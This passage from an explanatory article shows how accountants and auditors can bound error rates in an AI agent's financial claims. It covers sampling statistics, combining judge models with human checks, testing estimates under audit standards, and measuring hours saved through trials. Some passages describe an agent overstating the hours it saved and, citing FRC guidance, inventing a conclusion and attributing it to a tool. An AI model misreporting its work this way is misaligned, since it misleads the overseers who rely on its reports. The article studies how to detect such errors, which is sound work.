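Both methods work only for errors that someone could prove, because confirming a finding requires evidence. The pump maker can plant an outdated failure rate in the warranty calculation and see whether its accountant notices. It can't test the accountant by changing the 1,100 saved hours to 1,300, because a reviewer could not show that either number was wrong.

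## How many claims must be checked to bound the error rate?

If an accountant checks 100 randomly chosen claims from the pump maker's reports and finds no errors, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.95% of all its claims are wrong. With 300 claims and no errors, the limit falls to 0.99%. Both figures assume that the accountant recognizes every error.

### Bounds from a random sample

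Suppose a share p of all the claims is wrong. One randomly chosen claim is right with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true error rate were higher than that, a sample without errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. A handy approximation is 3/n. When the sample does contain errors, the bound is the error rate at which the chance of finding that many or fewer is 5%, according to the binomial distribution:

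| Claims checked | Bound with no errors | Bound with one error | Bound with three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.66% | 7.57% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.57% | 2.56% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.77% |

Bounding the error rate at 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 claims and finding no errors, and few agents could produce that many claims without an error. Even DeepSeek, which had the lowest error rate in the investment memo study (1.17%), would have at least one refuted claim in about 97% of random samples of 300 claims.

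The total number of claims has little effect on the bound unless the sample is a large share of that total. A sample of 300 with no errors gives almost the same bound for 100,000 claims as for 10 million. If the pump maker has only 1,000 claims, the bound is tighter, and we can be 95% confident that at most eight of them, or 0.8%, are wrong.

The accountant has to choose the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps checking until the bound looks good enough has many chances to stop when the sample happens to contain unusually few errors, so the real confidence is lower than 95%.

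### Allowing for missed errors

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as testing less than 100% of the items in an account to evaluate the whole. According to the PCAOB, the evaluation of a sample concerns only how likely it is that the sample includes existing errors. A reviewer can still examine an error in the sample and mistakenly approve it.

If the accountant catches 60% of errors, a random claim will be both wrong and noticed with a probability of 0.6 times the error rate. A clean sample of 300 puts a limit of 0.99% on that product, so the limit on the error rate itself is

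0.99% / 0.6 = 1.7%.

The 60% recall is also uncertain. If it comes from a test in which the accountant found 12 of 20 planted errors, the 95% lower bound on recall is only about 39%, which raises the limit on the error rate to 2.5%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so this limit holds with 90% confidence, not 95%. Planting more errors may therefore lower the limit more than checking more claims would.

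### Claims from the same report

The binomial formula treats each checked claim as a separate draw. This is accurate if the accountant numbers every claim from the past year and draws 300 numbers at random, even though errors cluster in certain documents. The formula no longer applies if the accountant, to open fewer documents, picks six reports and checks all 50 claims in each.

The formula that reduced nine judge models to about two independent votes gives a rough correction. If errors within a report have a correlation of 0.1, then 300 claims from six reports are worth about

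300 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) = 51

independent claims, and a clean sample supports a bound of about 5.7%. In the extreme case, each report is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The accountant has then made only six independent checks, and the bound is 39%.

Even 300 separately drawn claims can bound the error rate only for the reports that already exist. To estimate the rate for next year's reports, the company has to generalize from 12 months of the agent's work, and one unusual month, such as the first after an acquisition, could contain more errors than the other 11 combined.

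### Sampling dollars instead of claims

An error count gives a wrong $40 taxi fare the same weight as a wrong $400,000 sale. That is reasonable when readers will copy individual figures from a report, or when a claim has no dollar value, such as a statement that somebody reviewed an invoice. A bank that lends against a company's accounts cares more about how much of the total dollar amount is wrong.

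Monetary-unit sampling gives every dollar the same chance of selection. Suppose the accountant wants to make 100 selections from the pump maker's $10 million of entries. The accountant lists the entries with a running total, picks a random dollar within the first $100,000, and selects the entries containing that dollar and every 100,000th dollar after it. A $50,000 entry is ten times as likely to be selected as a $5,000 one, and an entry of $100,000 or more is certain to be selected.

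If none of the selected entries is overstated, the 95% upper limit on total overstatement is about 3% of $10 million, or $300,000. Partial errors count in proportion. If one selected $20,000 entry should have been $15,000, it is 25% overstated, and the limit, calculated with the usual table of factors, rises to about $344,000.

Sampling by dollars helps most when a few entries hold much of the money. Suppose 100 of the company's 10,000 entries average $50,500 and the other 9,900 average $500. The large entries hold just over half of the $10 million, but 100 entries drawn with equal probability would include only about one of them. With sampling by dollars, about 50 of the 100 selections would be large entries.

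Auditors still use the method. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, gives example documentation for it in its *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026). In a typical conclusion from HighBond's audit software guide *Monetary unit sampling*, there is a 95% probability that the misstatement does not exceed $28,702.70, which is less than the $29,000 the auditor would tolerate.

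The method is poor at finding amounts that are too low. If the agent enters a $90,000 supplier bill as $9,000, the chance of selecting it falls from 90% to 9%. A bill that the agent never entered isn't on the list, so no sample can include it. To find such errors, the accountant has to start with suppliers' statements or later bank payments and check that each one has an entry. For the same reason, the $300,000 limit would give no assurance that the warranty provision is large enough.

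### Stopping early without cheating

Auditors can also sample until the estimate is precise enough, provided they use a bound that stays valid whenever they stop. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops one for the share of money that is misstated. For each possible share, a program starts with an imaginary $1 and bets, as the audit results come in, that this share is wrong. It rules out the share if the $1 ever grows to $20. Bets against the true share are fair, so the chance of ever ruling it out is at most 5%. The audit ends when the range of remaining shares is narrow enough.

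An AI system can help by scoring how suspicious each transaction looks. The range narrows faster if the scores predict what the auditor finds. Otherwise, the method comes to give them little weight, so the guarantee does not depend on the AI. Shekhar and colleagues wanted this protection because nobody knows in advance how accurate such a system will be on a new company or period.

### Combining a judge model with human checks

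A judge model can grade thousands of claims in the time an accountant needs for a few. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues use a small human-checked sample to correct the results of a large automated one. Suppose a judge flags 4% of 10,000 claims. People check another 400, drawn at random from the same reports, and find 6% of them wrong. The judge flagged only 3.5% of those 400, so it came out 2.5 points too low. Adding the difference gives

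4% + (6% − 3.5%) = 6.5%.

The estimate is correct on average whatever mistakes the judge makes. Its precision does depend on those mistakes. Let F be 1 if the judge flags a claim and 0 if it does not, and let H be 1 if a person finds the claim wrong and 0 otherwise. With N claims graded only by the judge and n also checked by people, the variance of the estimate is

var(F) / N + var(F − H) / n.

In the example, people found 24 of the 400 claims wrong and the judge flagged 14. Suppose 12 of those flags were right. The judge then missed 12 errors and raised two false alarms, so it disagreed with people on 14 claims, and the variance is

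0.0384 / 10,000 + 0.0344 / 400 = 0.00009.

The square root is 0.95 percentage points, and 1.96 times that gives a 95% confidence interval of 6.5% ± 1.9 points. The 400 human checks alone would give 6% ± 2.3 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the second term, so having the judge grade a million claims would barely narrow the interval.

A worse judge can make the result less precise. If only six of the 14 flags had been right, the judge would have disagreed with people on 26 claims, and the interval would have widened to ± 2.5 points. When errors are rare, this basic version usually saves human checks only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer claims than people find wrong.

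A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight estimated from the human-checked claims. A weight near zero ignores a useless judge, so in large samples the result is never less precise than human checks alone. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human checks the combination is worth:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

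where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, and N now counts all the claims. The better judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.41, which makes the 400 human checks worth about 660. The worse one has a ρ² of 0.09, and the 400 are worth about 437. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using a judge at all below 0.2.

### Tests on language models

Evaluators of language models have begun to use the method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and human verdicts were used for only 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 per rival. They repeated this with 1,000 random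 splits of the data.

Intervals based on the judges' raw verdicts were meant to contain the true preference rate 90% of the time, but for three of the six combinations of judge and rival, they never did. PPI++, which uses human verdicts to correct the judges', produced intervals that contained the true rate close to 90% of the time for all six. Those intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the ordinary formula gives intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human verdicts alone. Correcting the weak judges' verdicts therefore made the intervals more reliable but did not reduce the human labor needed.

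Arawjo cites a 2025 study by Eyre and Madras in which prediction-powered inference sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics when there were very few human labels. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 labels and recommends 30. For financial claims, even 30 is probably too few, because errors are rare. If 2% of claims are wrong, a random sample of 30 will contain no errors more than half the time. If the judge also flags none of the 30, the software treats the judge as perfect. The exact binomial bound is safer in that case, since it gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate.

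The correction is necessary even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, judges reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect agreement. Standard tests on their raw verdicts still found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The company also has to keep the 400 human-checked claims away from whoever writes the judge's instructions. Otherwise, the judge will do better on those claims than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

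The human-checked claims must also be a random sample. Most versions of the method assume that earlier results do not influence which items people check, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). An accountant who finds an error in the inventory section and then checks more of that section would violate this assumption. Newer versions relax it.

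A company with several checkers can use fewer human labels if it makes more assumptions. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, modeled how the scores of several classifiers are distributed for each true answer. With 20 to 100 labeled items and 1,000 unlabeled ones, their estimates of accuracy and similar measures had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labels alone. However, the method gives a best guess rather than a guaranteed bound, and the guess depends on how well the model fits the scores.

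### Working backward from a judge's error rates

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the older correction, which uses a judge's recall and false-positive rate, to test whether an error rate is below a chosen limit.

Suppose the pump maker wants to show that fewer than 5% of its claims are wrong, using a judge with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If exactly 5% were wrong, the judge would flag

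5% + (80% − 5%) × 5% = 8.75%

of them. But the company knows the judge's two rates only from a human-checked sample, say 20 wrong claims and 380 correct ones. If L is the limit, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the variance to allow for is

0.0875 × 0.9125 / 10,000 + L² × r(1 − r) / 20 + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f) / 380.

The first term covers the 10,000 claims that the judge graded, and the other two cover the uncertainty about the judge. The square root of their sum is 1.19 percentage points. For 95% confidence, the company subtracts 1.645 times this figure from 8.75%, so it passes the test only if the judge flags fewer than 6.8% of the claims. A flag rate of 6.8% corresponds to an estimated error rate of 2.4%.

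The 400 human verdicts alone would pass the same test with an error rate of about 3%, so using the judge makes the test harder to pass here. About 80% of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge does help, and find that having to estimate its two rates adds substantial uncertainty. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, working backward is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. On the Chatbot Arena data, working backward gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful in practice.

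### When a measured error rate expires

A bound applies only to the system that produced the sampled claims. If the pump maker switches its agent to a new model, rewrites the instructions, connects a new data source or starts reporting on a foreign subsidiary, last year's 0.99% is at best a reasonable guess about this year. Having the judge grade the new agent's work while reusing the old human labels may not produce a valid new bound.

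*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. Two judge models graded answers to biology questions from two older models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same estimates of the judge's error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse according to one judge and 22 points worse according to the other. Both confidence intervals excluded the true difference. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the same error rates did not fit both models. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

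Replacing the judge requires no new human checking, because the company can run the new judge on the claims people have already checked and recalculate the correction. Replacing the agent generally does, because people have to check a sample of the new agent's claims. One exception is a new agent that differs only in how many of its claims are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that working backward from the judge's recall and false-positive rate still gives the right answer on average if those two rates stay the same, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. But a new agent may well make errors that are harder to spot, which would lower the judge's recall.

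Checking a small random sample of claims every month gives some warning of a rising error rate. If the rate jumps to 5%, a sample of 25 claims has a 72% chance of containing at least one error. If it rises only to 2%, the chance is 40%, so several months could pass before anyone notices. Pooling the 12 samples gives 300 claims a year, but the resulting bound applies to the year's average error rate, which could hide a bad month after an update.

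### When the checkers don't know either

All these methods treat the human verdict as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* states this explicitly, and assumes that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Treating the verdict as the truth works for revenue claims, where the accountant can check the sales contracts.

Of the 1,000 claims in the pump maker's reports, the accountant could not settle 288, so a random sample of 300 would include about 86 of them. If the other 214 contained no errors, counting the 86 as errors would put the upper bound on the error rate at about a third. Leaving them out would lower the bound to 1.4%, but that bound would cover only claims the accountant could settle.

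The company could instead ask experts whether each warranty provision in a sample of 300 looks reasonable. If they accept them all, it can be 95% confident that the same experts would reject fewer than 1% of the agent's provisions, but the share that are actually wrong could be higher. *EuroExec* (2026), an expert evaluation of how language models handle executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. The experts could also all make the same mistake, such as accepting a failure rate from a pump the company no longer sells, and having them check more provisions would not reveal it.

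## How is an estimate tested when the true value never appears?

An accounting estimate is a reported amount that nobody can measure directly, such as the pump maker's $310,000 warranty provision. Auditors have tested such figures for decades by examining how the company arrived at them. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (2026) reports that companies have started using AI in the estimates that auditors review, so these methods now have to cover language models too. The figure of 1,100 saved hours has to be tested differently, with a randomized trial.

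### What the standards ask for

American auditors of listed companies follow the PCAOB's AS 2501. Auditors in many other countries follow an international standard, IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, which took effect for financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2019. Both standards give auditors three approaches, which they can combine:

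- test the process the company used to make the estimate;
- make an independent estimate and compare the two;
- look at what happened after the date of the accounts.

Under the international standard, an auditor who tests the company's process also examines how management chose one figure from the possible ones and what it disclosed about the uncertainty, according to IAASB's *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches*. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor evaluates whether the estimate follows the accounting rules and is "reasonable in the circumstances". Neither standard requires the auditor to show that an estimate is true.

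### Method, data and assumptions

Suppose the pump maker's agent multiplied the number of pumps under warranty by the share that will still need a repair and by the cost of a repair:

15,500 × 4% × $500 = $310,000.

The accountant first asks whether this method suits the purpose. A single failure rate works if the company sells one kind of pump with one kind of warranty, but it would be too crude if half the pumps had a five-year warranty. If the company used a different method last year, the PCAOB requires the auditor to find out why it switched.

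The data here is the count of 15,500 pumps. Because the warranty lasts two years, the accountant can compare the count with two years of sales records and check that the same sales appear in revenue. Leaving out pumps sold through dealers would make the provision too low, even if the rest of the calculation were sound.

That leaves two assumptions, the 4% and the $500. The PCAOB treats an assumption as significant if, for example, a small change in it would greatly change the estimate, it is open to bias, nobody can observe it, or it depends on what the company intends to do. The $500 could depend on the company's intentions. If it is based on repairs in the company's own workshop, but the board plans to close the workshop and pay contractors $650, the provision rises to $403,000. The auditor would look for such a plan in budgets and minutes.

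The 4% is the failure rate of the old pump. The company replaced that pump in September 2024, so by September 30, 2026 the two-year warranties still in force covered only the new one. An accountant who asks where the 4% came from will find the mistake without knowing the correct rate. The PCAOB allows companies to rely on past experience, but only if they account for changes since then.

### Changing one assumption

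A sensitivity test changes an assumption and recalculates the estimate:

| Assumptions | Provision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4% need a repair, at $500 each | $310,000 | |
| 4%, at $550 | $341,000 | +$31,000 |
| 5%, at $500 | $387,500 | +$77,500 |
| 5%, at $550 | $426,250 | +$116,250 |

An error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start with a threshold of 5% of annual pretax profit. The pump maker earned $300,000 in the third quarter, so its threshold would be $60,000 if that quarter is typical. A 10% rise in repair costs would not be material by itself, but a rise of one percentage point in the failure rate would be.

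The accountant can also work backward from the $60,000. Each percentage point in the failure rate adds $77,500, so the provision is materially too low if the true rate is above about 4.8%. The accountant can then ask whether there is good evidence that the rate is below 4.8%, without knowing the exact rate. The test can't supply that evidence because it only shows how much the assumed rate affects the provision.

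The last row of the table is $7,750 higher than adding the two separate changes would give, because the higher cost also applies to the extra repairs. This is one reason the PCAOB has auditors evaluate assumptions in combination as well as one at a time.

### An independent estimate

The company's payments for repairs provide a second route to the provision. It spent $110,000 on warranty repairs in the third quarter, nearly all of it on the new pump. If sales are steady and failures are spread evenly over the two years of cover, the cost of repairing the pumps already sold will fall in a straight line from $110,000 a quarter to zero over eight quarters. The total is the area of a triangle:

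$110,000 × 8 / 2 = $440,000.

This estimate doesn't use the 4%, the $500 or the count of pumps, so an error in any of those would not affect it. But $440,000 is too high if pumps mostly fail in their first months, and it is probably too low if sales have been growing.

An auditor may prefer a range. Suppose the repair records support a failure rate between 5.2% and 6.2% and a cost between $480 and $520. The provision should then be between about $387,000 and $500,000, and the agent's figure is $77,000 below the bottom of that range. Another PCAOB standard, AS 2810, requires the auditor to treat the distance to the nearest reasonable value as a misstatement, which in this case is material.

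The PCAOB requires the range to contain only reasonable outcomes and to be supported by enough evidence. Otherwise an auditor could avoid an argument with the client by choosing a range of $200,000 to $700,000, which would include almost any figure. Even the carefully chosen range is $113,000 wide, nearly twice the $60,000 that counts as material. Two companies with identical pumps could therefore report provisions that differ by a material amount, and an auditor could reasonably accept both. Unlike a forecaster's 90% range, the auditor's range also has no stated probability of containing the eventual repair bills.

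### Bills that arrive later

By the end of November the company will have two more months of repair bills. To compare them with the provision, the accountant needs to know how much of it those two months should use up. On the same assumptions as before, the remaining cost shrinks with the square of the time left, so after two of 24 months the company should have spent

1 − (22/24)² = 16%

of the total. A provision of $310,000 implies bills of about $49,500, and one of $440,000 implies about $70,300. If the actual bills come to $73,000, they fit the higher figure much better.

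The bills are evidence only to the extent that they reflect conditions on September 30. The accountant should leave out repairs to pumps sold in October and check whether anything else has changed. For example, a contractor's price rise agreed in November is weak evidence of what the company should have expected in September. The PCAOB warns that the more time passes, the more likely it is that conditions have changed. After two years the company will know exactly what it paid, but the total will include the effects of many events that nobody could have foreseen.

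### How past estimates turned out

Auditors also compare earlier estimates with what happened. Reviewing prior-period outcomes is among the tests in Learnsignal's *ISA 540 Auditing Accounting Estimates*, a guide for accounting students. AS 2501 has no separate step for this, although it does ask whether assumptions fit historical or recent experience. Suppose the pump maker's record looks like this:

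| Date of provision | Provision | Repairs paid over the next two years |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | $285,000 | $291,000 |
| September 2023 | $290,000 | $284,000 |
| September 2024 | $295,000 | $304,000 |

All three provisions were within about 3% of the bills, and there is no sign that management prefers low figures. But all three covered the old pump, for which 4% was a good assumption, so the record is good evidence for the method but doesn't support using 4% now.

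The September 2025 provision of $300,000 is more informative, although its two years are not over. The company should have spent about three-quarters of it, or $225,000, in the first year, but it spent $295,000. Checking unfinished estimates this way would have exposed the problem a year before the full result was available.

A pattern of poor results is stronger evidence of bias than a single one, which may be bad luck. The PCAOB requires auditors to look for bias in estimates both individually and in total, because estimates that might each be reasonable could together turn a loss into a profit. For example, a company could choose a slightly low warranty provision, a slightly low allowance for unpaid bills and a slightly high value for old inventory.

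### When a language model produced the figure

All of these tests still apply if an agent made the estimate, but three of them get harder.

The agent may give different answers on different runs. Suppose the accountant runs it ten times on the same files. Seven runs use the old pump's failure rate and give $310,000, two use the recent repair payments and give $440,000, and one leaves out 2,250 pumps sold through dealers and gives $265,000. The $440,000 answer is the best supported, but the accountant can discover this only by comparing the inputs. It would therefore be a mistake to take the most common answer, or to treat the spread as a measure of how uncertain the repair bills are.

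Repeated runs also create an opportunity for bias. A manager whose bonus depends on profit might run the agent until it produced $265,000 and keep only that run. The PCAOB already requires an auditor to examine the company's choice when different methods give significantly different estimates, and I see no obvious reason to treat different runs more leniently. The company should save every run, along with the model version and the instructions. Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software is also safer, as with the balance sheet.

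The second difficulty is that an agent's explanation may not describe how it got the number. A model can write a persuasive justification for any figure, including one it copied from last quarter's report. People do this too, but an agent is easier to test. If the agent says it used a failure rate of 4%, the accountant can change the rate in its files to 6% and run it again in a fresh session. The provision should rise to $465,000. If the agent returns $315,000 instead, the stated rate did not determine the figure.

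This test shows that the agent uses the failure rate, but not that the rate is correct. The accountant should also check that the rate appears in a source document and that the stated inputs multiply to the stated total.

The third difficulty is that an independent estimate may rely on the same inputs as the first. Suppose the auditor gives the company's files to another language model, which estimates the provision at $305,000. This is weak confirmation, because the second model probably took the same 4% from the same folder. Models from different companies also share many errors. The PCAOB lets auditors use a company's data and assumptions in an independent estimate, but they must then test those inputs as they would when examining the company's own process. A second model is more useful if the auditor withholds the first estimate and gives the model only the repair payments, because its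 answer then depends on different evidence.

### What audit regulators say about AI

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published guidance on language models and agents in March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first from any audit regulator in the world. The guidance covers the tools that auditors use, but much of it also applies to the tools of the companies they audit.

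The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists five faults in a language model's output: made-up information, omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistency. It also warns that an agent that coordinates several programs may invent a conclusion and attribute it to one of them. In the pump maker's case, an agent might say that the repair database supports 4% when the database returned something else.

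The FRC is more optimistic about using models to check models. It suggests having one model review another's work, or having a model attempt a task several times before a person or another model picks or combines the answers. It also considers a review by the same model worthwhile if the instructions give it different priorities. This optimism seems justified for reasoning errors, such as applying an annual failure rate to a two-year warranty. But these checks would be unlikely to catch the use of the old pump's failure rate if nothing in the files showed that the pump had changed.

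An auditor can also misuse a correct answer. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarizes what it finds. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and so never looks for obligations that require a provision, which could leave a liability out of the accounts.

The FRC's guidance would accept a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool if the audit as a whole became less likely to miss something important. For example, a tool may examine every item in a population, where an auditor would have sampled, but give weaker evidence about each one. The FRC says it may be impossible to compare this evidence numerically with evidence from a sample, and leaves the decision to professional judgment. This is sensible, but it lets a firm follow the guidance without ever producing an error rate.

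The PCAOB has been slower. Its recent amendments on technology in audits do not specifically cover AI, according to CalCPA, the society of California accountants, so firms assume that the older standards allow it if they validate their tools. In November 2025, board member Christina Ho said that the PCAOB had fallen behind and that firms needed clear guidance on validating and documenting AI (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). AI was among the top priorities in dozens of letters later sent to the board (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026). The board updated its agendas around the start of October 2026, after its first public comment period (Hagy, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, 2026).

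American auditors can also consult a practice aid from their professional body, the American Institute of CPAs. The aid, described in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026), covers both companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' own use. It advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through other parts of the business. At the pump maker, an auditor might discover that a service team's AI tool had produced the failure rate that the finance agent used.

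### Bank supervisors and the end of SR 11-7

Banks use statistical models to estimate loan losses and the value of untraded assets, and bank supervisors have long issued guidance on testing those models. From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

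The new guidance does not cover agents or generative AI, which includes language models, because the agencies consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, and they exclude simple arithmetic. The guidance on testing would therefore apply to a regression that a bank used to predict warranty costs, but not to a language model that it used for the same estimate.

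The guidance is not binding even where it applies, and the OCC says it will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it is still useful to other companies. It covers checking that a method makes sense for its purpose (conceptual soundness) and comparing a model's results with what happened (outcomes analysis). Auditors do much the same when they test a company's process and review its past estimates.

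Banks still had to manage the risks of language models, even though the guidance excluded these models. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said much the same in May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by the summer, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the OCC had begun asking about AI in every routine examination.

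In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. It uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order, but it covers ordinary business software as well as the most advanced models. OCC (2026) says that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, an agent that posts the warranty provision directly to the ledger needs closer control than one that suggests a figure to the accountant.

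According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may also adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its testing to how much a model's answers vary and how often the supplier updates it. An annual review that suits a fixed statistical model could miss several updates to a language model. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, and its general advice does not explain how to decide whether a language model's estimate of loan losses is reasonable.

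### Why nobody can observe hours saved

An audit of the warranty provision at least has repair bills to work with. No bill will ever arrive for the 1,100 hours. For any one task, the saving is

time without AI − time with AI.

Timesheets record how long a task took with the agent's help, but not the counterfactual, which is how long it would have taken without the agent. Having the same employee process an invoice again by hand would not reveal the counterfactual, because the employee already knows what is in the invoice.

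Simply comparing invoices processed with and without the agent can badly misstate the time it saves. Suppose staff use the agent for easy invoices, which take 12 minutes by hand and 8 with its help, and do the hard ones by hand in 30 minutes. Comparing 8 minutes with 30 suggests a saving of 22 minutes per invoice, when the true saving is 4. Comparing this year with last year avoids that problem but creates others, because the staff, the suppliers and the number of invoices may have changed.

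Without the agent, the work might not have been done at all. If the agent writes 40 reports that would have taken five hours each by hand, it may claim to have saved 200 hours, but it saved none if nobody would have written them otherwise. The reports may still be valuable, but the hours saved don't measure that value.

### Recovering an average with a trial

A randomized trial estimates the average time saved across many tasks, not the time saved on each one. The company randomly chooses which tasks the agent helps with. Both groups then tend to have a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so the average time for the tasks done without AI can be used to estimate how long the others would have taken without it.

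Suppose the pump maker has 6,900 bookkeeping tasks in a quarter. It randomly picks 300 for staff to do without the agent, called a holdout group, and times them. It also times a random 300 of the other 6,600. The averages are 22 minutes without the agent and 16 with it, including the time staff spend checking and correcting its work. If the standard deviation is 15 minutes in both groups, the average saving and its 95% confidence interval are

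6 ± 1.96 × √(15²/300 + 15²/300) = 6 ± 2.4 minutes.

Across 6,600 tasks, that comes to 660 hours, with a range of about 400 to 920. A claim of 1,100 hours would be too high.

The agent could have reached 1,100 hours through a fairly small error. It claimed to save 10 minutes on each of the 6,600 tasks. If it knew from its logs that tasks took 16 minutes with its help, it must have assumed that they would take 26 minutes without it. The trial's estimate was 22 minutes. An error of 4 minutes overstates the time without help by only 18%, but it overstates the saving by 67%, because the saving is only 6 minutes.

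The trial does not show which individual tasks the agent sped up, and the agent may have slowed some down. Staff who know someone is timing them may work differently. They may also learn from the agent and use its methods on the holdout tasks, which would make the saving look too small. Assigning whole weeks or whole teams to work without the agent would reduce this problem but leave the company with fewer independent units to compare.

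A trial also cannot measure a quarter that has already ended. The 1,100 hours refer to the third quarter, when the company had no holdout group. A trial in the fourth quarter could make the claim more or less plausible, but it would measure only the fourth quarter. A holdout group is easiest to create before the company introduces the agent.

### Asking the model how long the work would have taken

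Asking a language model to estimate the counterfactual takes less effort than running a trial. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025), Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations between users and Claude and estimate how long each task would have taken a person without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

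Anthropic checked part of this by giving Claude descriptions of software tasks from open-source projects, whose developers had estimated each task in advance and then logged the hours they spent. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the logged times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the estimates put the tasks in the right order, and 0 would mean they were no help in ordering them. Claude did nearly as well as people who knew the projects, though neither did very well. Claude also tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

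The check supports modest uses of these estimates, such as finding which kinds of work probably take longest. It gives much weaker support for a total number of hours, because the rank correlation would be the same if Claude had doubled every estimate. Doubling the estimated time without AI could greatly inflate the saving. If a task really takes 20 minutes by hand and 15 with AI, the saving is 5 minutes, but an estimate of 40 minutes by hand would make it 25.

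The logged times also test only the first half of the calculation, which is how long people took without Claude. They don't test how long the same work would have taken with it. Anthropic acknowledged that the conversations leave out time people spend elsewhere, such as checking and correcting Claude's work. An accountant may get a draft reconciliation in two minutes and then spend 40 minutes finding the errors in it.

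### What developers believed and what the clock showed

METR measured how AI affected working time in a randomized trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

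For example, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. A developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would estimate that the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it, and would report saving about 30 minutes when AI had added 19.

METR tested people's beliefs about savings, not a language model's estimates, so its trial doesn't show that Claude's figures are wrong. METR also studied experts working on large software projects they had known for years, where AI may help least, while most of Anthropic's conversations involved other work. Still, if the pump maker's staff agree that the agent saved them 1,100 hours, their agreement is weak evidence, because people in METR's trial who had just done the work were wrong even about whether they had saved time.

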